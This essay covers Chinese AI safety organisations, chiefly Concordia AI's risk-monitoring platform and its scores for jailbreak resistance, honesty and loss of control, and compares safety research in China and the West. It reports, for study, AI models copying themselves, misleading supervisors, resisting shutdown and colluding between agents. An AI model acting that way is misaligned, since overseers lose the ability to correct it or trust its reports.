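Brian Tse founded Concordia AI and still runs it. He previously worked in investment banking at J.P. Morgan, among other jobs (SCAI, *Brian Tse*, 2025). Kwan Yee Ng, who leads the international work, came from Peking University's institute for international and strategic studies (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *Kwan Yee Ng*). In spring 2026 Concordia AI announced that seven more people would join over the coming months, in areas including research, events and safety testing.

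Tse and colleagues call Concordia AI a "mission-driven, independent social enterprise". Chinese national law has no separate category for social enterprises, so the phrase doesn't show whether the organisation is legally a company or a non-profit. Their description doesn't mention its income or donors either. These matter to anyone reading its test results, because a donor might own part of a company whose models Concordia AI tests.

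Much of its work consists of meetings. In early 2026 it co-hosted a workshop on AI crises with two Tsinghua institutes, the Carnegie Endowment and two Oxford groups, alongside the Munich Security Conference. This was a "Track II" event, in which people outside government discussed a problem that their governments might later have to negotiate about. Tse serves with Xue Lan and Andrew Yao on the steering committee of the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international statement of research priorities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Ng as a contributor.

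In October 2026 a delegation from Concordia AI visited OpenAI's headquarters and briefed its staff on China's approach to safety. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026) relays Politico's account of the trip, which also included New York, Washington and a private conference in Berkeley. Ng said the American researchers were especially interested in whether China would slow down if the United States did, and in how seriously Chinese companies took the risks. A rival developer or a state laboratory would probably have found it much harder to arrange such a visit.

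The drawback is that foreigners may depend on a few people for their picture of the whole country. On The Cognitive Revolution, Tse described the Chinese AI community as more focused on practical applications and less on self-improving AI than the American one. That may well have been right at the time. By September 2026, however, TC260 had warned about self-improving AI in the preface to its safety framework, so an American who had heard only the interview would have been out of date.

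### How the risk monitor works

Concordia AI's main testing project is its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which covers four areas: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia launched the platform with a report on the third quarter of 2025. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, a summary of that report, covers models from 15 leading developers worldwide.

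Each model gets a capability score and a safety score. The capability score reflects how much the model knows or can do in a dangerous field. The safety score reflects things like whether the model refuses harmful requests, resists jailbreaks and answers honestly. The table shows some of the tests.

| Test | What it measures | First results |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge useful for cyberattacks | Top score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
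| CyBench | Skill at "capture the flag" hacking puzzles | Top score rose from 25 to 40 in a year |
| BioLP-Bench | Finding faults in laboratory protocols | Four models beat human experts |
| SOSBench-Bio | Refusal of harmful biological requests | 15% of models refused more than 80% of requests; 35% refused fewer than 20% |
| StrongReject | Resistance to 31 jailbreak methods | 40% of models scored above 80; 20% scored below 60 |
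| MASK | Honesty | Only four models scored above 80; 30% scored below 50 |

The results depend heavily on the choice of tests. On SciKnowEval, another test of biological refusals, 40 per cent of the models refused more than 80 per cent of harmful prompts, compared with 15 per cent on SOSBench-Bio. A developer whose model does badly could reasonably ask why Concordia AI did not use more tests like SciKnowEval.

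The platform combines capability and safety into a risk index. Concordia AI's own weighting may be more complicated, but a simple index of this kind would multiply a model's capability by the safety it lacks:

risk = capability × (100 − safety) / 100

If a model scores 60 for capability and 90 for safety, its risk score is 6. If the next version scores 70 for capability and still 90 for safety, the risk score rises to 7. If capability instead stays at 60 and safety falls to 70, the risk score triples to 18. On an index like this, a developer with good safeguards can raise its risk score much more by neglecting them than by building a more capable model.

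Capability drove some of the risk in the first report. Reasoning models were far more capable than other models and about equally safe, and they made up most of what Concordia AI calls the "risk Pareto frontier". A model is on this frontier if no other model is both more capable and less safe. A model with almost no capability would qualify if its safeguards were the worst of all, so being on the frontier doesn't necessarily mean that a model is very dangerous.

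The first report's main finding was that risks had risen sharply. Over the previous year, the highest index reached by any model rose by 31 per cent for cyber offence, 38 per cent for biological risks, 17 per cent for chemical risks and 50 per cent for loss of control. But a record like this can never fall, even if one careless developer sets it and every other developer then improves. It is useful for judging the worst model a criminal could choose, but is a poor measure of how the industry as a whole is doing.

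The results for individual model families were more mixed. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude had low risk in every area throughout the year. The cyber, biological and chemical risks of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell, while the biological risk of Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply. The loss-of-control risk of xAI's Grok also rose sharply.

Open-weight models were on the whole about as safe as closed ones. But if the models were tested as released, their refusal rates are a poor guide to what an attacker could do with the open-weight ones after retraining them.

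### The 2026 findings

In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. This fits companies' incentives. A developer can train a model to refuse questions about pathogens, and a journalist can easily check whether it does, but customers rarely ask whether a model would mislead its supervisors.

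Safety against misuse is also easier to measure than safety against loss of control. A refusal is close to the behaviour that testers care about. Honesty on a test like MASK is an early warning sign, on the theory that a dishonest model may also misstate its abilities or intentions. A model could improve on such a test and still resist a shutdown, or do badly and never resist one. Stagnating scores on these tests are therefore a reason to worry, but they are weaker evidence about loss of control than refusal scores are about misuse.

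Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform at the Shanghai conference on 19 July. On 12 August it reported that multiple models had crossed a key threshold and that the risk indices had risen severalfold, far more than the 17 to 50 per cent in the first report. Part of the jump may come from a new scoring method, although models did get considerably better at hacking in 2026, as Zhipu found with GLM-5.3. An index that multiplies two scores can triple without any model becoming three times as capable, so the results on the separate tests are a better guide to what changed.

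### Working with the institutions it reports on

Concordia AI often works with the people it writes about. It developed its main risk framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose director, Zhou Bowen, spoke at Concordia's forum in July 2026. Concordia's newsletter also covers the laboratory and the standards group that Zhou chairs. The issue that announced the Munich workshop with Tsinghua also reported on the university's work on OpenClaw and summarised a lecture by one of its professors.

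In August, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that no Chinese lab had publicly delayed a model for safety before Zhipu's GLM-5.3. He may well have been right, but three months later Concordia and Zhipu published a joint open-weight framework and thanked him in it for his feedback. Readers who saw his remark at the time would have taken him for a disinterested observer.

Concordia AI is open about these partnerships, and its newsletter has a section on its own recent work. There is some evidence that the partnerships have not made it timid. It publishes scores under the developers' names, which CAICT mostly avoids. Its first report also put two American model families ahead of the Chinese ones, a result that a Beijing organisation seeking only to please its hosts would be unlikely to publicise.

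Partnerships are more likely to affect what Concordia AI leaves out than what it says. Someone there who thought the Shanghai AI Laboratory should not be testing its competitors' models would have to criticize a co-author. A critic with no joint project could also be blunter about Zhipu, which has not kept the promise it made in Seoul.

### Why there are so few independent groups

Chinese law makes it hard to set up a private group to study AI risks, though it does not forbid one. Under the national rules on social organisations, founders usually have to find a sponsor before the civil affairs authorities will register the group. The sponsor is a government department or a body the government has authorised, and it must keep supervising the group afterwards.

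Foreign funding is also hard to get. Under a law in force since January 2017, a foreign non-profit that wants to work in mainland China must either register an office with the police, which also requires an official sponsor, or file each temporary activity through a Chinese partner. People and organisations in China may not accept funding from a non-profit that has done neither. Other rules cover exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities, so a professor may be able to take part in a foreign project that would cause a small independent group a lot of trouble.

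Everything beyond this is inference. A ministry probably has little to gain from sponsoring a group that might embarrass it, and losing control of AI is still a strange subject to many officials. Founders can avoid needing a sponsor by registering an ordinary company, but their donors then usually lose the tax relief on charitable gifts. ChinaTalk blames the rules on philanthropy for the shortage of private money. But those rules can't be the whole explanation, because they allow rich people to give to universities, and a philanthropist may have paid for Tsinghua's safety hub. Donors may simply prefer a famous university to a small organisation with an unfamiliar cause.

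Competition from universities for staff seems a weaker explanation for the sector's small size, although universities offer degrees and names that employers recognise. If ChinaTalk is right about how many people would like a paid job in safety, a new group with money could hire good people fairly quickly, and the sector mainly lacks money and sponsors.

### What commercial firms sell

The state has created a market for safety services, so companies that sell them have an easier time than non-profits. By March 2026 the regulator had listed more than 6,000 filings. Alibaba had 67 registered products and algorithms, and DeepSeek had three.

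For ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, Nick Corvino posed as a student with a start-up and messaged sellers on Taobao, China's largest shopping website. They offered to prepare a generative AI product's filing for 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000). One promised to write the documents in 15 working days, said the official review would take about four months, and offered a full refund if the application failed. A large developer would hardly notice the fee, and a small one may recover it, because many cities offer subsidies only to companies that have completed the filing.

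Such a seller makes money when the regulator approves the product, so it has no reason to look for dangers the regulator doesn't ask about, and a good reason not to mention any it finds.

Larger firms sell technical services as well as paperwork. RealAI, a security company linked to Tsinghua, attacks clients' models to test them, filters content and monitors models after launch. It is also interested in interpretability and loss of control. Corvino rates many of its papers highly, but the company would not tell him how many customers it had. BotSmart (博特智能), which also sells a translation pen, tests models for "ideological alignment" and uses its own model to judge their output.

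Baidu, ByteDance and NetEase offer similar services, often built on their older cybersecurity products. ChinaTalk reports that Zhipu uses NetEase to test its models for dangerous capabilities before release. This is the most encouraging example in the article, since the filing rules do not require such tests. However, Zhipu is the client and can decide whether anyone else sees the results.

BotSmart claims that China's AI safety market exceeded 89 billion yuan in 2024 and could reach 242 billion by 2028, an annual growth rate of 22.3 per cent. Those figures would actually require growth of about 28 per cent a year. Corvino is also sceptical, because a start-up that builds on Qwen uses a model that has already been through the regulator's review and so needs to buy less compliance work. Regulators have also shown little reaction when leading Chinese models did badly on tests of whether they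 would help with chemical or biological weapons.

He thinks agents could change this. A list of forbidden words does little to stop an agent from sending a payment to the wrong person. If the authorities held companies liable for whatever their agents did, companies would need testers who could find real faults, and RealAI would have more reason to look for them. This is a reasonable guess, but liability could also make companies keener to keep the test results private.

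### Whether universities could do the same work

The best argument that China doesn't need more groups like Concordia AI is that its universities already do most of the research, and a professor's salary doesn't depend on next year's donations. Academics can also publish unflattering results about powerful companies, as Fudan's group did when it named the models that copied themselves, including several from Alibaba.

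The argument works well for research but less well for monitoring. Running the same tests on new models every quarter is useful to anyone who wants to know whether models are getting safer, but the work is dull, and conferences would stop accepting papers about it after a few rounds. The students who built the tests would also leave when they graduated. A university could hire permanent staff, but it would need money to pay them, and grants for original research are poorly suited to that.

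Independent groups could also ask questions that are awkward for a professor who owns shares in a developer or for a laboratory that depends on a city government. Concordia AI appears to have neither tie, but this is uncertain because its funders are unknown.

This gives Concordia AI only limited freedom to criticise the state. It pointed out in its newsletter that CAICT's published results had narrowed during 2025 to hallucinations and the security of coding models. This criticism of a body under the industry ministry was fair but very polite. An organisation that needs officials at its events can't go much further, and a university in Beijing would have to be about as careful.

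Independence from companies is therefore the more realistic benefit, but it is fragile while the sector has only one well-known group. If Concordia AI lost its main source of income, whatever that is, it would stop publishing its quarterly figures. It could reduce this risk by publishing enough of its test set-up and scoring for a university to continue the series.

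## How the division compares with the United States and Britain

A few American companies publish very influential safety research, and no Chinese developer is known for anything comparable. But American universities also publish a great deal of it, and some well-funded American developers publish almost none. So it is about half right to say, as people often do, that Western companies do their own safety research while Chinese companies leave it to professors.

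### Western papers by type of institution

The best recent count is *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), which covers research on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. It found 795 papers on safety and reliability from six American universities, including Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, and 383 from five companies: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

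The universities' share, about two-thirds, depends on which institutions were sampled. Adding a seventh university would raise it, and the study left out British universities, non-profits and government institutes. It also defined safety broadly, including bias and problems with models already in use. Even with these limits, the figures clearly show that American academics do much of the safety research themselves rather than leaving it to companies.

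Company papers have far more influence than university papers, at least by citations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for their safety work than any of the six universities, although the data seem to omit OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations and helped make RLHF a standard method. But many people who cite such a paper just want to build a better chatbot, so citations measure influence on the industry better than they measure progress on safety.

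Company research is also concentrated in a few firms. After dividing credit among co-authors, Strauss and colleagues attribute 1,527 papers on generative AI to the five companies, including 969 to Google DeepMind. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026), a set of notes by a contractor who spent several weeks mapping the field, says that DeepSeek and Elon Musk's xAI "basically don't have safety teams". Safe Superintelligence, an American start-up that had raised $3 billion, seemed to have published only a 217-word manifesto and a link for job applicants. These are one person's impressions from public information, and the companies may do unpublicised work.

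An older study, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), examined what the leading companies chose to work on. It found 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024 that could help prevent large-scale accidents or misuse. It included a paper only if the company had put it on its website or employed its first author.

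| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Unlearning | 2 |
| Deliberately built examples of misaligned models | 1 |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 |
| Control of AI systems that may be misaligned | 0 |

Commercial incentives explain much of this list, since better use of human feedback also makes a chatbot more pleasant to use. They explain interpretability research less well. Delaney and colleagues suggest that it may reflect the history and values of Anthropic, which wrote most of the interpretability papers.

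"Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies" identified three topics likely to progress slowly without outside money: examples of misaligned models, safety by design and interacting AI systems. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has since worked on safety by design, with SafeWork-R1, and on interacting systems, with tests for collusion between agents. A state laboratory can evidently take up subjects that companies neglect, though there is no evidence that it chose them for that reason.

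The count of 80 is probably too low. In the comments on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a post about the study, the interpretability researcher Arthur Conmy estimated that the study had missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability work from the period. A co-author of the study replied that neither of its search methods had found those papers, and that adding them by hand would treat the companies inconsistently. Ryan Greenblatt, who himself works outside the companies at the safety non-profit Redwood Research, also commented, arguing that research outside them had probably contributed more to safety overall. He rightly warned that counting papers is a poor way to settle the question.

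Conference papers support the same conclusion. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a critique of how the field treats racism, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of the total in 2020 (about 35 papers) to 6.4 per cent in 2025 (about 1,290). The counts are worldwide and not broken down by institution, but even if Delaney and colleagues missed half of the three companies' papers, those companies could account for only a small part of these safety papers.

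Comparable figures for staff are harder to find. In a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people working on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. That would be a few hundred people, a tiny number compared with those working to make the models more capable.

### Five jobs and who does them

The table gives one Western example for each of five jobs, with the nearest Chinese counterpart.

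| Job | Western example | Nearest Chinese counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing alignment methods | Anthropic, with Constitutional AI | Peking University's alignment group, with Safe RLHF |
| Testing unreleased models | UK AI Security Institute | Zhipu's outside security partners, for one model |
| Publishing risk thresholds | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework with Concordia AI |
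| Training new researchers | MATS, a mentoring programme | None of the same kind; Tsinghua's safety hub may become one |
| Paying for independent work | Coefficient Giving, a large American funder | None that is publicly known |

In Constitutional AI, a model judges answers against a written set of principles, which reduces the need for human annotators. Anthropic could develop the method and use it in its own chatbot, Claude, whereas Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University needed an outside developer to adopt Safe RLHF.

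Western academics also invent methods that companies often have little reason to develop. Researchers at Berkeley proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system tries to do what a person wants but starts out unsure what that is. The system therefore has a reason to ask questions and accept correction. Delaney and colleagues describe the idea as a possible way to reduce power-seeking, but companies have much less commercial reason to develop it than to improve RLHF.

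American companies seem to get academic ideas mainly by hiring the academics. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly few papers written jointly by their two groups, although researchers constantly move between them. Chinese universities publish many papers with companies. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that Zhejiang University, Tsinghua and Peking University have the most papers with industry co-authors at leading conferences. This ranking covers all AI research, and large universities tend to top any such list. But it suggests that a lack of contact with academics is not what keeps Chinese companies from doing more safety research.

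The countries differ more in who sets risk thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy for monitoring and responding to dangerous abilities, and a California law passed in 2025 requires large developers to publish such policies. In China, the main thresholds come from outside the companies that decide whether to release models.

Companies that set their own thresholds can also change them. According to Cognitive Revolution, Anthropic has since dropped the firm commitments in its policy about what it would do if a model became dangerous. Outsiders can notice such a change when the policy is published. GovAI, a British non-profit, has studied how independent reviewers could check whether companies follow their frameworks. Reviewers would have little to check in China, because the developers that promised frameworks in Seoul never published them.

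Silva objects that most Western frameworks cover only weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and set no threshold for racial discrimination. Two exceptions are Nvidia's framework, which includes unlawful discrimination at scale, and that of the Canadian company Cohere. The Chinese chatbot standard has many questions on discrimination but none specifically on loss of control. A developer could therefore satisfy the main document in one country while doing almost none of what the other country's document covers.

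The difference in training partly reflects a difference in available jobs. MATS pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders to find out what skills they needed. A Chinese programme could teach the same skills, but it would have far fewer employers to interview. The joint doctorates at the Shanghai AI Laboratory already teach some of them. GovAI recently offered longer-term posts to three of its former research scholars, a step that Chinese graduates in the field most often lack.

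Private money pays for much of the independent safety research in the West. Three philanthropic organisations supported the study by Strauss and colleagues, which is quite critical of the leading AI companies. Nathan Labenz thinks the great strength of the American system is that a few people with an unpopular idea can pursue it for a decade if they persuade one rich patron to back them. Chinese law and the habits of Chinese donors make this much harder.

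A field that relies on a few funders will tend to share their blind spots. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* found the same names recurring in senior or advisory posts at different organisations, and many belonged to funders, though nobody suggested anything improper.

Donors can also end up paying for the early work of a private company. Ought, an American non-profit that did alignment research, sold its intellectual property to a new company, Elicit, in 2023 and moved most of its staff there. Elicit later raised $22 million from investors. Tsinghua's relationship with Zhipu raises a similar question about who should benefit from research that others paid for.

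### What government testers can see before release

Britain's AI Security Institute tests some models before their release, but only with the companies' permission, because it has no legal power to demand an unreleased model. The company decides which version the testers get, how long they have and whether they can switch off the model's safeguards. Testers normally do not receive the weights, so they can't retrain the model freely.

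The American government's testing body also depends on voluntary agreements. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most advanced systems to share their safety test results with the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Even under that order, officials would have received the developers' own results, which are less useful than a chance to run the tests themselves.

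Chinese officials have more power over a model's launch than American or British officials do. According to Cognitive Revolution, they kept companies from launching ChatGPT-style services for about six months in 2023 while the government wrote the standards. But the regulator's review deals mostly with content, so the regulator could approve a model without learning whether it can break into a computer network.

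The British institute's tests cover severe risks much better than China's review does, but the institute cannot require companies to submit their models. Either government could fix its weakness without copying the other's whole system. Britain could give its institute a legal right to test the most capable models, and China could add tests of dangerous abilities to the review that companies already have to pass.

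China also divides the work among more organisations. In 2024, IAPS recommended five Chinese organisations as counterparts to the British and American institutes. It considered CAICT the best match for evaluations, TC260 the best match for standards, and the other three suited to international cooperation. A foreign government that wanted to compare test methods and agree on a standard would have had to talk to at least two of them.

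In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies. These evaluators could in principle watch a dangerous ability emerge during training, or read about a failed test that the company didn't plan to publish. Zhipu's security partners, who saw GLM-5.3 only after its training, had no such opportunity.

The value of the pledges depends on their terms. An evaluator whom the company chooses, pays and can dismiss is much like an employee. Evaluators should be able to publish their findings without the company's approval, apart from details that would help an attacker, and the company should say in advance what happens if the evaluators object to a release. The pledges are also voluntary, so a company could abandon them if they became inconvenient.

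### The gap without OpenAI and Anthropic

Labenz concluded after his trip that American models had stronger safeguards than Chinese ones on average, but that the American lead would be slim without OpenAI and Anthropic.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that ten American developers release models, and two score 90 for safety while the other eight score 60, for an average of 66. If ten Chinese developers average 57, the gap is 9 points. Without the two highest-scoring American companies, the gap falls to 3 points, so those two companies account for two-thirds of it.

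The published results fit the first part of his argument well. In Concordia AI's first monitoring report, GPT and Claude had a better record than xAI's Grok. Cognitive Revolution reports that Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, an American non-profit, found OpenAI's and Anthropic's models the hardest to jailbreak, Gemini and Grok easier, and Chinese models easier still.

But Gleave's order does not show how far apart the groups are, and the Chinese models still come last without the top two. To test the claim properly, someone would have to calculate the American average with and without OpenAI and Anthropic, using the same tests for everyone. Labenz did not do this, and says he has not checked what Concordia AI's combined scores mean for the models' actual behaviour. His claim that the gap would be slim is therefore plausible but unproven. (Anthropic sponsored the episode, which matters a little because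 the argument is flattering to Anthropic.)

A fairer comparison would remove the two best companies from both sides. A measure of how well safeguards protect people should also give more weight to the models that people use most. In the invented example, if the two leading companies had 80 per cent of American users, the weighted American average would be 84. Leaving out those companies would then ignore most of the protection that users get.

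The comparison also mixes nationality with openness. Labenz found Concordia AI's comparison of closed and open-weight models the most informative. The closed models, mostly American, were generally at or above the 45-degree line, and the open ones, mostly Chinese, tended to fall below it. Some of the gap could come from filters that companies run on their own servers, though Concordia tests models through the developer's own service where it can. Comparing American open-weight models with Chinese ones would help to separate the effect of nationality from that of openness.

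His argument is most useful as a warning against explaining companies' safeguards by country. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are all American, but their safeguards differ. Delaney and colleagues note that reducing large-scale risks was an important motive for founding Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, which may explain their safeguards better than their location does. They also warn that such motives may weaken as more money is at stake.

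### Access and independence

A safety researcher inside a company can see things that no professor can. Strauss and colleagues list users' conversations, safety incident reports, fine-tuning data and internal test results. The researcher can also try a method on the company's best model and perhaps get it into the next release.

A company that does its own safety research has a stake in the result. Delaney and colleagues worry that a company could design an evaluation that looks rigorous but is easy to pass. Paying an outside firm to do the evaluation only partly solves this, because the firm may be lenient to win more work. The same problem affects the Chinese businesses that prepare filings for developers.

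The choice of topics may also reflect the conflict of interest. Strauss and colleagues counted a little over twice as many papers on generative AI from the six universities as from the five companies, but more than six times as many on misinformation (53 against 8). The difference was nearly as large for medical uses, though universities have medical schools and would probably write more about medicine anyway.

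Companies can also stop publishing. Google DeepMind published far fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, possibly for competitive reasons. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that frontier laboratories are disclosing less and that independent tests do not always confirm what developers report. If this continues, American companies will become more like Chinese ones in how little they disclose, however much safety research they do in private.

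Academics can choose awkward subjects more freely, but American professors often have to give up some of that freedom to get access to a company's internal work. Strauss and colleagues say that academic partnerships usually limit access tightly and require the company's approval before publication. A professor who refuses those terms can still test the public version of a closed model, but cannot retrain it.

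Academics don't face this choice with open-weight models, which most Chinese developers release. But the weights contain no record of what users did with the model or what went wrong during training.

Strauss and colleagues propose different levels of access to that information. Approved academics would get limited samples of data from models in use, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Companies and researchers would also get some legal protection. The plan would be difficult anywhere because the records could expose users' secrets as well as the company's mistakes. American companies would probably resist the regulators' access most. In China the regulator already has considerable power over companies, so letting academics publish their findings would be harder.
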